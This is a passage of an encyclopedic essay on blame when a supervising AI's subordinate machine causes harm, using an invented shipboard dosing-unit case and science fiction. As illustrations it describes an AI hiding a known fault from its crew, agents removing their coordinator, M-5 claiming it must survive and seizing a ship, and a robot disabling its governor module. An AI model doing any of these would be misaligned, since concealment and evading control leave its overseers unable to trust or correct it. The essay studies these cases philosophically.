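# Moral responsibility of AI systems for harms caused by subordinate automated components

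## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

The moral responsibility of AI systems for harms caused by subordinate automated components is a topic in moral philosophy, law and the study of artificial intelligence. It concerns cases in which one AI system directs other machines and one of those machines injures someone. The directing AI may have detected the danger and let it continue, even though it did not inflict the injury itself, and the people who work alongside it may also have known of the danger. The topic covers who deserves blame, who must pay for the damage, and who owes the victims an explanation.

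A *supervising AI* is an AI system that assigns work to other automated systems and can monitor, correct or stop them. A *subordinate component* is an automated system that acts on a supervising AI's instructions or under its oversight. The *crew* are the people who work with the supervising AI and come to share its knowledge.

### The dosing-unit case

This report uses one invented case throughout. An AI runs the medical bay of a passenger ship. It sends orders to a subordinate dosing unit, a machine that measures out and delivers passengers' medicines. The AI can stop the unit at any time, and the crew can switch it off by hand. The unit develops a fault and begins to give wrong doses.

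| Day | Event | Who knows of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong dose kills a passenger | Nobody |
| 2 | The AI detects the fault | The AI |
| 4 | A wrong dose kills a second passenger | The AI |
| 5 | The AI tells the crew | The AI and the crew |
| 8 | A wrong dose kills a third passenger | The AI and the crew |
| 9 | The crew stops the unit | The AI and the crew |
| 10 | The crew must decide whether to tell the passengers | The AI and the crew |

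The machine, the fault and the injury are the same in all three cases, but who knew about the danger differs. With the death on day 1, the question is whether anyone can be to blame for a danger that nobody had noticed. By day 4 the AI had known for two days and had told no one, so if anyone was to blame for letting the unit run, it was most obviously the AI, and much depends on whether a machine can be to blame at all. By day 8 the crew had known for three days, and the difficulty is how to divide the blame between them and the AI.

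The case leaves open why the AI waited three days to speak and why the crew waited four days to act. Their reasons could matter a good deal, since perhaps other patients would have died without the unit. The case also uses "knew" loosely for the AI, to mean that it had detected the fault and could act on that information. It is disputed whether this is the kind of knowledge that blame requires.

A few years ago such a case belonged mostly to science fiction, but companies now build software with the same structure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a research product in which a lead agent (a language model that uses software tools on its own) delegates to specialised subagents that work in parallel. In the company's account, which Willison quotes on his weblog, the lead agent plans the research and then creates the agents that carry out the searches. In *Intelligent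 AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect AI agents to delegate to one another far more, and they hold that delegating assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. One of their worries closely fits the ship case. In a long chain, agent A instructs B and B instructs C. If each complies with any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, a harmful one can pass down the whole chain without any agent examining it. These examples do not involve an AI in charge of a ship's medicines, but the chain of command already exists, and a later section describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did harm.

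### Cause, blame and cost

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about machines often shift between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to separate these meanings, and Boxer goes through it sense by sense in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, a duty of his post. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Later writers divide the senses differently. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four, while *A Structured Taxonomy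 of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2011) distinguishes six.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, with or without fault. Both a storm and a captain can have it. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which defines a cause as a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, and the set would no longer guarantee the outcome without it. For the death on day 8, the set contains the fault, the order for that passenger's medicine, the AI's failure to stop the unit and the crew's failure to stop it. If any one of these had been absent, the passenger would have lived, so the unit, the AI and the crew all bear causal responsibility.

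But the test gives the same result for day 1. A stop would have saved that passenger too, although nobody had any reason to order one. It therefore takes little to be causally responsible for a harm. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but far from sufficient for blame. They mention that NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people hear blame in it.

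*Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act, omission or outcome. *Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates how this differs from causation with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but blame looks misplaced. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An event is *attributable* to a person who brought it about by a voluntary act and could have foreseen the result, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. The person is *accountable* for it if they also fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care, so that resentment and a demand for an apology are in order. If a crew member left the unit running on day 6 because two other patients would have died without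 it, the decision would be attributable to her, but she might have nothing to apologise for.

*Liability* is a duty to bear the cost of a harm, and the law can impose it without blame. In English-speaking legal systems, claimants usually sue for negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, they must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Such a claim might well fail for the death on day 1. Under strict product liability, however, the maker of a defective unit may have to pay the family no matter how careful it was. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so people and companies bear the cost.

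A criminal conviction, unlike a duty to pay compensation, condemns a person as well as imposes a burden. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, discusses an English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing, or having any way to know, that it is happening. He calls such a conviction unjust. A duty to pay compensation for the death on day 1 is therefore easier to justify than a guilty verdict.

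### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The *control condition* requires that the blamed agent could have prevented the harm. The *knowledge condition* requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what was happening. Duff illustrates both with a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase in a hallway. The visitor lacked control if a child ran into him and sent him stumbling, and he lacked knowledge if he opened a door and someone had just put the vase behind it. He caused the breakage in both cases but is not to blame for it.

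On the ship, the AI and the crew could have stopped the unit on any day, including day 1, but on day 1 they had no reason to. The power to stop something gives people only weak control if they have no reason to use it. For this reason, some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes on the knowledge condition, although the orthodox view keeps the two separate.

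A further question is whether the AI, which had control over the unit, also had control over itself. Porter and colleagues think no AI system does. They describe AI systems as "non-voluntary actors" that cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, and their framework therefore excludes machines from moral responsibility. A reader who says that the AI "could have stopped the unit" on day 3 may mean only that a working stop command existed. Blame requires more than that, and how much more is controversial even for humans. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an action he could not have avoided, as long as he did it for his own reasons. To apply his argument to the ship, suppose that the crew decides on day 6 to leave the unit on, and nobody knows that the switch does not work. The crew could not have saved the passenger who died on day 8, but their choice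 was as bad as it would have been with a working switch.

Lack of control at the moment of harm does not always excuse a person, either. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, sets off anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. It argues that he is responsible even though he could not control the car during the seizure, because he understood the risk, weighed it and took it, and that a person who deploys an autonomous machine is in the same position. If that is right, whoever put the dosing unit into service knowing it could fail is not excused by the fact that it acted alone. The chapter acknowledges that this argument applies only to consequences that people could and should have foreseen.

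*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four kinds of awareness that responsibility plausibly requires: awareness of what one is doing, of its moral significance, of its consequences and of the alternatives. Each requirement is contested. On day 4 the AI was aware of a fault, but it may not have connected the fault with the death on day 1 or predicted that the next wrong dose would be lethal. Some philosophers hold that a blamed agent must have believed that an event of exactly this kind might follow. Others require only the belief that someone might come to harm, and an AI with a fault report from a machine that dispenses drugs would meet that weaker standard much more easily.

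An agent can be to blame for a harm without having been certain it would happen. The encyclopedia's example comes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. A man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar, who this time told the truth about what he was selling. The man's belief that it was arsenic had too little support to count as knowledge, but nobody thinks him less guilty for it. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further and argues that an agent who is merely unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead. By that reasoning, doubt would do little to excuse an AI that rated the fault as probable and kept the unit running while it gathered more data, or a crew that spent days 5 to 8 wondering whether the AI was right.

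The words "should have known" apply mostly to day 1, when nobody knew of the fault but somebody may have been to blame for not knowing. Suppose that the AI's task list included a daily calibration check and the AI skipped it, or that an officer signed for an inspection that never took place. Philosophers call an omission like this a benighting act, because it leaves the agent ignorant later. On a strict view, the agent is to blame for the later harm only if it skipped the check fully aware that doing so was wrong. Most philosophers reject this view because it would excuse nearly everyone who is careless without noticing it. Some of them say it is enough that the agent had an awareness that was not consciously in mind at the time, and others say that a vice such as laziness or arrogance is enough. If there was no missed check and no warning sign, the death on day 1 was an accident for which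 nobody is to blame, though a manufacturer may be liable.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of cases like this one tend to conflate three questions: whether the AI can be blamed at all, whether a supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's actions, and whether silence afterwards is a separate wrong. A person can answer any one of them without settling the others.

Whether the AI can be blamed depends on what kind of thing it is. Porter and colleagues say it can't be, because it does not act voluntarily. The handbook chapter agrees about today's machines, because blame is pointless unless it can affect its target, but leaves open whether future machines could be blamed. If the AI can't be blamed, the death on day 4 may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems called for though nobody meets the conditions for it. It may not be one,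 because the people who left an AI in sole charge of the unit may bear some responsibility.

Whether a supervisor answers for a subordinate depends on the relation between them, and the same question would arise if the AI were a ship's doctor and the unit a nurse. A supervisor can be to blame for her own failure to supervise well. She can also bear *vicarious responsibility*, which is responsibility for another agent's conduct because of the relation between them. In civil law, employers bear it for wrongs their employees commit, and military law has a related doctrine of command responsibility. The deaths on days 4 and 8 mix the two kinds of responsibility, because the AI and later the crew had failings of their own. If nobody had skipped a check, day 1 is a test of vicarious responsibility alone, since only their relation to the unit could then make the AI or the crew answerable.

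Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that a ship's captain is responsible for getting the people aboard safely to their destination, not just for trying to. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that the responsibilities of public office rest on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. If that were also true of machines, an AI system's authority over a subordinate component might make the system answerable for harm the component causes, without anyone having to establish what mental capacities the system has. Porter and colleagues would reject this extension, since they hold that an AI system has tasks but no duties.

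By day 10 the unit is off, so silence from then on kills nobody, unless passengers who survived a wrong dose need treatment. The earlier silences helped to cause deaths, because the AI kept from the crew between days 2 and 5 the one fact that would have let them act, and the crew then failed to warn passengers between days 5 and 9, when they could have refused the medicine. If silence from day 10 on is wrong, it must be for some reason other than causing deaths.

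Duff argues that in ordinary morality people must answer even for harm they did by blameless accident, because it is up to them to supply the explanation that clears them. In his example, a man drives into a neighbour's parked car, perhaps because he swerved to miss a child. Even if he is not to blame, the neighbour will expect him to explain and can criticise him if he walks away without doing so. On this view, the crew could be innocent of all three deaths and still do wrong by hiding them. Applying the argument to the crew needs some care, because Duff's driver did the damage himself, while the crew was two steps removed from causing the deaths.

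Criminal courts generally work the other way round. The prosecution must first prove the offence, including the guilty state of mind, and the accused does not have to answer until it has done so. A crew that takes legal advice on day 10 may therefore be told that it need not say anything. That advice could be legally correct, but the passengers would still have a claim to an explanation.

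## How stories assign blame for harm done by a machine's parts or subordinates

Science fiction writers imagined machines that command other machines decades before companies built them. In several of their stories, one of those machines kills someone, and the plot is about who is to blame.

### What fiction can and cannot show

A novelist can establish as fact that a machine knew of a fault, or that it knew and could not act, whereas people can dispute whether a real AI system "knew". A story can therefore remove one condition of blame, keep everything else the same, and let readers see whether they still want to blame anyone. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reads Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a long thought experiment about rules for controlling machines. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, likewise use Martha Wells's novels as scenarios and leave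 aside whether the technology in them is accurate.

For the same reason, stories are not evidence of what real systems are like or how often they go wrong. Wells can write that a machine feels guilty whether or not any machine could. Asimov wrote, in a passage Clarke quotes, that his laws of robotics had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories, so his robots malfunction as often as he needed them to. Detective stories also need a culprit, because an accident for which nobody is to blame, as the death on day 1 may have been, is a disappointing solution to a mystery. The ending is tidier if the culprit confesses or dies. Two of the culprits below kill themselves once an investigator has found them out, so neither has to offer a defence.

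Audiences can disagree about who did the harm even when they watch it happen. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), an AI called Ava whispers something to Kyoko, another machine, and a knife that Kyoko is holding later goes into the back of their maker, Nathan. Slocombe and Dennis quote three published readings of the film in which Kyoko stabs or helps to kill him. They think Ava may only have told Kyoko to stand in the corridor with a knife raised, and that Nathan steps back onto the blade. On their reading, Kyoko is a tool, and critics see an attacker because they project intentions onto the machine that holds the knife. This reading depends on Kyoko having no mind, which they call likely rather than certain. The disagreement gives some reason to doubt a first impression that the machine that did the act is the one to blame.

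The works compared here are Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), Stanisław Lem's short story "Ananke", Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) and its sequel *Artificial Condition* (2018), and Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Service Model* (2024).

| Work | Who did the harm | Who knew beforehand | Who could have stopped it | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Naked Sun* | Robots that each carried out part of a poisoning | The roboticist who instructed them | The roboticist | The roboticist |
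| "Ananke" | A ship's computer that overloaded during a landing | Nobody | The man who trained it, or whoever gave him the job | The man who trained it |
| *Ancillary Justice* | A ship's mind, through a body it controlled | The ship and the ruler who gave the order | The ruler, and perhaps the ship | The ruler and the ship |
| *All Systems Red* and *Artificial Condition* | Security units and other machines infected by malware | Nobody foresaw deaths, though the saboteurs knew they had sent malware | The saboteurs | At first a security unit, later the saboteurs |
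| *Service Model* | A robot valet | Nobody, as far as the valet can tell | The valet, if it had a choice | Unsettled for most of the book |

### Blame that moves up to whoever gave the order

The first of the three laws built into the brains of Asimov's robots forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. *The Naked Sun* takes place on Solaria, a planet where robots do all the work. While the detective Elijah Baley is investigating a murder there, a roboticist named Jothan Leebig, who knows how to evade the first law, uses the robots of Hannis Gruer, the head of security, to poison Gruer's drink. Clarke describes the method. A person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and neither robot has any reason to think that it is hurting anyone.

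Baley concludes that the first law, despite its usual wording, forbids a robot only from doing what it *knows* will cause harm. The ignorance that makes the robots innocent also makes them useful to a murderer, because anyone who controls what they know can use them to kill. As Clarke puts it, humans are not protected from the actions of robots just because no single robot can harm a human. Leebig was working to exploit this weakness on a larger scale, with crewless spaceships controlled by robot brains. These would not recognise that other ships usually have people in them, so they could destroy those ships without breaking the law as they understood it.

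Asimov clears the robots completely, and readers are likely to agree with him. His acquittal of Gladia Delmarre is less convincing. Baley came to Solaria to investigate the murder of her husband, Rikaine, one of Leebig's opponents. Leebig had instructed a household robot to detach its arm and hand it to Gladia during a quarrel with her husband, and she struck him with it and killed him. Afterwards she remembered nothing. Baley keeps her part secret because he believes the Solarian way of life had driven her to a breakdown. But unlike the robots, which lacked a fact, Gladia knew she was hitting a man, and her only possible excuse is that she had lost control of herself. Leebig's guilt for arranging the scene doesn't remove hers, though readers can easily forget this because he is so much worse.

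On day 1 of the dosing-unit case, the AI and the unit are both in the same position as the robots with the milk. The AI sends an ordinary order for medicine, the unit carries it out, and neither has detected anything wrong. But here there is no Leebig behind the orders. Tracing them back leads at most to a person who skipped an inspection, and perhaps to nobody.

By day 4 the AI knows about the fault and the unit is still taking its orders, so the AI's position is something like Leebig's. It lacks his wish to kill, which is a large difference, but it has the information that would have changed what happened. The crew has more authority than the AI but lacks this information. Leebig had both authority and knowledge, so Asimov never had to decide which of them made him guilty. If authority is what matters, blame for the death on day 4 should pass over the AI to the crew, which seems unfair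 because nobody had told them. It is more plausible that blame passes up only as far as someone who knew or should have known. The crew reaches that position on day 5, three days before the last death.

Clarke noticed that Asimov's laws barely cover chains of command among machines. Several of the stories put one robot in charge of others, which could work only if a human had told each subordinate robot to obey it. He suggests adding a law that a robot must obey a superior robot unless this conflicts with a higher law. Under this law, a dosing unit that detected its own fault would refuse the AI's order, because the ban on harming people ranks above obedience, but a unit that couldn't detect the fault would go on dosing. Clarke also argues that someone else must be able to review and override the most senior member of any hierarchy. The ship formally meets this requirement because the crew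 has a manual switch, but between days 2 and 5 the crew depends on the AI to tell them that they should override it.

The narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* does not have the robots' excuse. It is the mind of a warship, the *Justice of Toren*, and it also operates many human bodies, taken from captives whose personalities the empire it serves destroyed. The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, orders the ship to shoot Lieutenant Awn, one of its own officers, to whom it is devoted, and it uses one of its bodies to do so. The ship knows who she is, what a gun does and that she does not deserve to die, so its only possible excuse is that it could not disobey. Leckie makes that hard to accept by having the ship turn its gun on the ruler immediately afterwards, though perhaps only the horror of the first killing made the second possible. The one body that survives, which takes the name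 Breq, spends almost twenty years preparing to kill the ruler, but it does not believe the ruler's guilt removes its own.

Nobody in the novel would blame the body that pulled the trigger, because it has no separate mind (although whether one mind in many bodies is a single agent is a difficult question). Leckie's ruler also has many bodies, but they have split into factions that are secretly at war. Blaming whoever gave the order assumes that a single will was behind it, which is not always true in large human organisations either.

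The dosing-unit case would resemble the *Justice of Toren* if the crew had told the AI on day 6 to leave the unit running. The crew would then bear part of the blame for day 8. The AI would keep some blame too, unless it was unable to refuse. Having a stop command would not prove that it could refuse, just as the ship's physical ability to lower its gun in the novel does not prove that the ship could.

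Wells's story "Compulsory" (2018) is about an order to do nothing, which is closer to what happens in the medical bay. A mine worker named Sekai is about to die in a shaft. The mine's central computer orders a nearby security unit to stay where it is, because a safety robot is on its way. The unit can see that the robot, 200 metres above, will arrive too late, so it disobeys and saves her. It can do so only because it has secretly disabled its governor module, the device that forces units like it to follow orders. Had the module been working, the unit would have had a very good excuse for not helping. The unit blames the mine owners rather than the computer, because they were too stingy to pay for more safety robots. On the passenger ship, the equivalent of the owners would be whoever decided that a single AI could watch over the medicines without a second check.

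### Blame that moves back to whoever trained the machine

In Lem's story "Ananke", nobody gives a harmful order. The new spaceship *Ariel* crashes while landing, and Pirx, an experienced pilot on the committee of inquiry, traces the disaster to Cornelius, a former commander who had trained the ship's computer. According to *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, a guide on the Polish cultural website Culture.pl, Cornelius had lost his flying job when others discovered his obsessive-compulsive personality. His meticulousness seemed a good quality in a trainer, but he taught the computer to check things over and over, as he did, and at the crucial moment of the landing it had far more tasks than it could process.

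Pirx sends Cornelius the message "Thou Art the Man", the title of a detective story by Edgar Allan Poe, and signs it as a member of the committee. Cornelius understands it and, according to Culture.pl, accepts responsibility for the crew's deaths and shoots himself.

Lem's account of the cause is convincing. A machine can take on its trainer's habits, and a habit that does no harm during training can be fatal when time is short. The case for blaming Cornelius is much weaker. He did not want the ship to crash and apparently did not foresee that it would, so blame depends on whether he should have foreseen it. The driver with epilepsy understood the risk he took, whereas Cornelius would have had to realise that his thoroughness would pass into the computer and that the computer would then run out of capacity. Whoever appointed him may have been better placed to see the danger, if they knew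 why he had stopped flying, but the story ends without holding them to account. Cornelius's acceptance of responsibility proves little, because an obsessively conscientious man would be likely to accept blame even for something he could not have predicted, and he dies before anyone can question him.

The dosing-unit case does not explain why the AI waited from day 2 to day 5 to tell the crew, but "Ananke" suggests a possible reason. If its trainers had penalised it heavily for false alarms, the AI might have spent those three days running test after test on the unit, each of them reasonable, while a passenger died. Some of the blame for that death on day 4 would then shift to the trainers, and more would if anyone had warned them that an AI trained this way would be slow to report a real emergency. The trainers would bear little blame for the death on day 8, because by then the AI had warned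 the crew, which had its own reasons for waiting.

Blaming an AI's training can also go too far. All the AI's habits come from its training or design, including any that would have led it to speak up in time. If having been trained were enough to shift all the blame to its makers, no machine could ever be blamed, and a similar argument would excuse a badly brought-up human. Lem avoids this difficulty because the *Ariel*'s computer isn't a character and nobody is tempted to blame it.

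### Blame that stays with the machine

The narrator of *All Systems Red*, who calls itself Murderbot, is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue. A company rents it out to guard people. It believes it once killed many of the clients it was protecting. At this point it says that it lost control of its systems and that the company then gave it a new governor module, which it hacked "so that it wouldn't happen again." The company had also wiped its memory of the event, but only partly, because a wipe does not reach the living tissue in its head.

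In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot travels to the mine where the killings took place to find out what it did. It can think of only two possibilities: either it killed the people because of a malfunction and disabled its governor module later, or it disabled the module so that it could kill them. Both explanations assume that the cause lay in the machine that did the killing. The AI of the ship it is travelling on points out that it has skipped other questions, such as whether the killings happened at all, whether someone from outside used Murderbot to carry them out, and who benefited. These are good questions for any inquiry into a machine.

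A rival mining operation sent the site malware hidden in an update, intending to shut down the hauling machines long enough to get its own shipment out first. The malware instead spread to the central security system, and from there to everything that could move. The security units killed people and attacked one another. Four machines of another type, built for sex, were not infected. They walked into the massacre without orders to try to reset the security system by hand.

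Wells comes close to a controlled comparison by putting two sets of machines in the same place on the same day, only one of which had lost control of itself. Murderbot admires the four machines that tried to help, and later frees another of their type because of them. Murderbot killed people while under the malware, but Slocombe and Dennis conclude that it is not culpable for what it did in that state. They also notice that it still describes hacking its module as its own act, and that this was the only thing in the episode it chose. They argue that Murderbot is an unreliable witness to its own mind, and that it judged itself a murderer, as its name shows, without having the evidence.

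The saboteurs are the obvious people to blame, but Wells gives them a partial defence. They meant to delay a shipment and never intended a massacre. If foreseeing that someone might be harmed is enough for blame, they are to blame as long as they foresaw it, and anyone who sends hostile software to a site with armed machines should foresee it.

The dosing unit is like Murderbot on the day of the massacre in that it did the killing but had no control over the fault. It is a simpler case because the unit has no mind that could lose control. "The unit killed her" is true as a statement about causes but doesn't establish who is to blame, and it could do harm if it stopped anyone from asking where the fault came from. If a careless supplier had sent the unit a corrupted update, for instance, the supplier would be to blame even for the death on day 1.

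#### Governor modules and harm done through others

Wells's governor module raises a further problem for a machine that commands others, because it can stop a machine from killing while still allowing it to recruit somebody else who might. Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between preventing a machine from thinking of a harmful act, from wanting it, and from doing it. They examine a scene in *Artificial Condition* in which a machine with a working module wants to kill its owner, who knows this but is not worried because the module will stop it. The machine then hides the words "Please help me" in a package it sends to Murderbot.

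A module that can only veto actions could prevent a supervising AI from giving a passenger an overdose but still let it allow a subordinate component to do so. The AI could also stay silent on day 3, because there would be no action to veto. Asimov described the same gap in "Little Lost Robot", where engineers remove the words about inaction from the first law. In Clarke's retelling, such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it, and then decide to let it fall. The AI does something similar on day 4 when it leaves an order standing for medicine that it knows may come out wrong, although it could still stop the order.

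Real research on "ethical governors" began with a similar veto. Slocombe and Dennis describe an early design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for autonomous weapons, which rejects targets forbidden by the laws of war. Alan Winfield and his colleagues proposed a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and, if some are safer than others for a nearby human, picks the safest. This rule covers inaction, because carrying on as before is one of the options. It would probably have led the AI to stop the dosing unit on day 2, if the simulation included what the unit was about to do. But the rule was written for one human at risk, so it would not give a clear answer if other patients depended on the unit to survive. A later variant lets the governor send the system back to look for more options when all the available ones are too dangerous. If the AI had to choose between running a faulty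 unit and depriving patients of medicine, this search might have found the option of telling the crew.

None of this makes the AI a moral agent, and Winfield's group took care not to call its robot ethical in any formal sense. The choice of module still affects blame, because people can criticise a company for fitting one that forbids direct harm but ignores harm through subordinates.

#### A killing without a motive

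Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Service Model* opens with a valet robot named Charles discovering that it has cut its master's throat while shaving him. It doesn't remember deciding to do this and can find no reason for it. It believes it must be defective and leaves the house to have itself examined. The Wonk, a companion it meets, is convinced that Charles has become free and chose to kill its master. Tchaikovsky holds back the reason for most of the book while the two argue.

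Both accept that Charles held the razor. If Charles is right, the death was a malfunction, and Charles is no more to blame than the razor. On the Wonk's account it was murder, and Charles has gained free will but is guilty. It is similarly unclear whether HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, malfunctions or acts intentionally. Murderbot, Wells's narrator, feels guilty and turns out not to have been in control, whereas Charles reports no guilt, and readers still can't rule out that it chose to kill. So a machine's own opinion of its guilt is poor evidence either way, at least in these two authors' stories.

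The AI's silence on days 2 to 5 of the dosing-unit case raises a version of this puzzle. If an inquiry found no order, rule or test that explained the delay, the crew would face the choice between Charles and the Wonk. Either the silence was another fault, this time in the AI, or the AI had decided to keep quiet. A fault would lead the inquiry to the manufacturer. If the AI had decided, some people would want to blame it, while others would say that a machine's "decision" is only a fault that nobody has located yet.

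### Blame that settles on nobody

"Flibertigibbeting", a short satirical story published online in 2026, is the log of a minor AI agent on a spaceship. The agent interprets sensor data, has about a minute to live and works under an AI coordinator. When the coordinator passes on a request to help design a large expansion of the ship's computers, the agent worries that this breaks a rule against advancing too fast. It reassures itself that a higher-ranking agent with more information would have caught any violation. Then it finds a message board where thousands of other agents have noticed the same problem. The officer who supposedly requested the work does not exist. The agents vote to remove the coordinator, and the narrator replaces it.

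Now that it has the access it lacked, it learns that the ship is carrying about 3.4 billion people in suspended animation, apparently without their consent. Fewer than 2 per cent are dying of the process, but that could still mean tens of millions of deaths. It briefly wonders whether its superiors are doing the right thing, and decides they are, because the humans are alive and its first instruction is to secure the survival and flourishing of humanity. It goes back to the computer expansion and starts a new agent, whose log begins with the same sentences as its own.

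The story's author changes the narrator's knowledge and power, the two main conditions of blame, but keeps its character the same. At the start the narrator can plead ignorance and say it could not have done much. A few seconds later it knows and has considerable power, and it carries on. Its earlier suspicion of the coordinator was justified, yet replacing the coordinator made no difference to the people in the hold. As satire, the story presents a one-sided case, since every agent on board reasons equally badly and no human is awake to object. But the excuses are recognisable. Each agent cites a rule, in some cases one written by another AI, and assumes that the checking happens elsewhere.

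The death on day 8 could happen this way without a villain. The AI might reason that it has told the crew and that stopping the unit is now their decision. The crew might reason that the AI can stop the unit and would surely do so if the danger were serious. Each would be taking the other's silence as a sign that the unit was safe. Neither excuse would be good, because both knew about the fault and could turn the unit off.

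### How the patterns compare

The patterns lead to different answers about the death on day 4. Following the orders upward puts the blame on the AI, which knew of the fault and left the unit running, while following the training backward puts it on whoever made the AI slow to report. Blaming the machine that acted means blaming the dosing unit, which makes no sense. The other two answers are compatible, since the AI could be to blame for waiting, if machines can be to blame at all, and its trainers for making it likely to wait. Asimov and Lem do not divide blame in this way, because each builds a mystery around one guilty man. Leckie does divide it, in a revenge story whose narrator has little trouble identifying the ruler who gave the order.

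Mysteries are also of limited help because they settle blame by uncovering a hidden fact. In *The Naked Sun*, "Ananke" and *Artificial Condition*, an investigator finds out who instructed the robots, who trained the computer or who sent the malware, and the blame follows almost at once. An inquiry into the death on day 1 might go the same way if it turned up a skipped inspection or a bad update. But by the death on day 8, the crew already knew what was wrong. An investigator could establish every fact, including the crew's reasons for waiting, and would still have to judge whether those reasons were good enough and whether the AI, having given its warning, should have stopped the unit without asking.

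## How stories treat machine remorse and the decision to tell

Most of the stories discussed so far end soon after someone identifies the culprit. Other writers are more interested in what comes next, when a machine must live with the harm it did and the people around it must decide whom to tell. The crew of the passenger ship reaches this point on day 10, with the dosing unit off and three passengers dead.

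### Machines that punish themselves

Remorse is the pained recognition of having wronged someone, with a wish to undo or repair the wrong. Nobody can observe another being's pain directly, so writers have to show its effects, such as an apology, a breakdown, an attempt at repair or a self-inflicted punishment. A novelist can state outright that a machine suffers, but television writers rarely do, so viewers must judge from its behaviour, as an inquiry into the ship's AI would.

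In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, a computer called M-5 takes control of the starship *Enterprise* for a trial. During a war game, it fires at full power on friendly ships and kills several hundred people. Reactor's review, *The Ultimate Computer*, describes how Captain Kirk stops it. M-5 tells him that it must survive to protect humanity. When he accuses it of murder, it replies that it cannot have committed any, so he tells it to scan the *Excalibur*, one of the ships it attacked, where everyone is dead. M-5 then shuts down and lowers the *Enterprise*'s shields. Spock, the science officer, concludes that it is guilty and is committing suicide.

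According to Memory Alpha, an online encyclopedia of *Star Trek*, M-5 calls killing a crime against the laws of man and God and shuts down because it believes the penalty is death. The writers offer this admission and self-inflicted punishment as proof of remorse, but a machine without feelings could produce both. It could deduce that it must die from the premises that murderers must die and that a scan shows it has committed murder. M-5 also goes from flat denial to complete acceptance as soon as the scan results arrive, which looks more like a program correcting a false belief than like someone coming to terms with a massacre.

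TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, on a fan site, gives a different explanation. Richard Daystrom, who invented M-5, had copied patterns from his own brain into its circuits, and M-5 is penitent because Daystrom would be. If a copy of a mind includes its emotions, M-5's remorse could be real. But Daystrom himself shows little remorse, so if M-5 inherited his conscience, it seems to have acted on it more than he did. When Kirk lets him reason with the computer, Daystrom begins by telling it that it is committing murder and ends in a bitter tirade about his career, which Spock stops by knocking him out.

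The strongest reason to doubt M-5's remorse is that it endangers the people still alive. About twenty people are aboard the *Enterprise* when M-5 drops the shields, and the surviving ships have permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. M-5 could have let Kirk call off the attack by restoring the communications it had cut off, but it leaves that to the engineer. An agent that cared about the dead as people, and not only about having broken a law, would surely have thought of the crew. Great Books Guy (2022), a personal blog, describes the shutdown as atonement, but it also quotes the ship's doctor, McCoy, who says afterwards that compassion is "the one thing no machine ever had", which, if true, means M-5 accepted its punishment without feeling sorry for anyone.

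In Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI has had about eight hundred years to think about what it did in a war. The novel is set in the Culture, a civilisation run largely by immensely capable AIs called Minds. This Mind now looks after a ring-shaped habitat with some fifty billion inhabitants. During the war it was the mind of a warship, and it destroyed inhabited habitats to keep them from the enemy, killing thousands of people who had stayed behind. It tells a composer that it made itself watch them die. It has asked him to write a symphony for the night when light from a star that exploded in the war reaches the habitat. When the performance ends, the Mind destroys itself, together with a visitor who had come to kill it and who also wants to die.

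M-5 admitted its guilt only when Kirk confronted it with the bodies, whereas this Mind had accused itself long before anyone else did. It also spent centuries looking after people, which is a kind of repair, and the habitat survives its death. A machine without feelings could do all these things. It could store a record of each victim, commission music and follow a rule to retire after a certain number of years. But it would have no obvious reason to watch the deaths, since watching served no military purpose. Banks's readers don't have to weigh this evidence, because he tells them throughout these novels that Minds have feelings.

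This Mind's feeling is less clearly remorse. It doesn't clearly believe that it made the wrong decision, and a person can grieve for life over deaths he caused and still think he had to cause them. The Mind also lost its twin in the same war, and after eight centuries it may simply be tired. Banks leaves open whether its death is a confession of guilt.

### A breakdown over a choice between two patients

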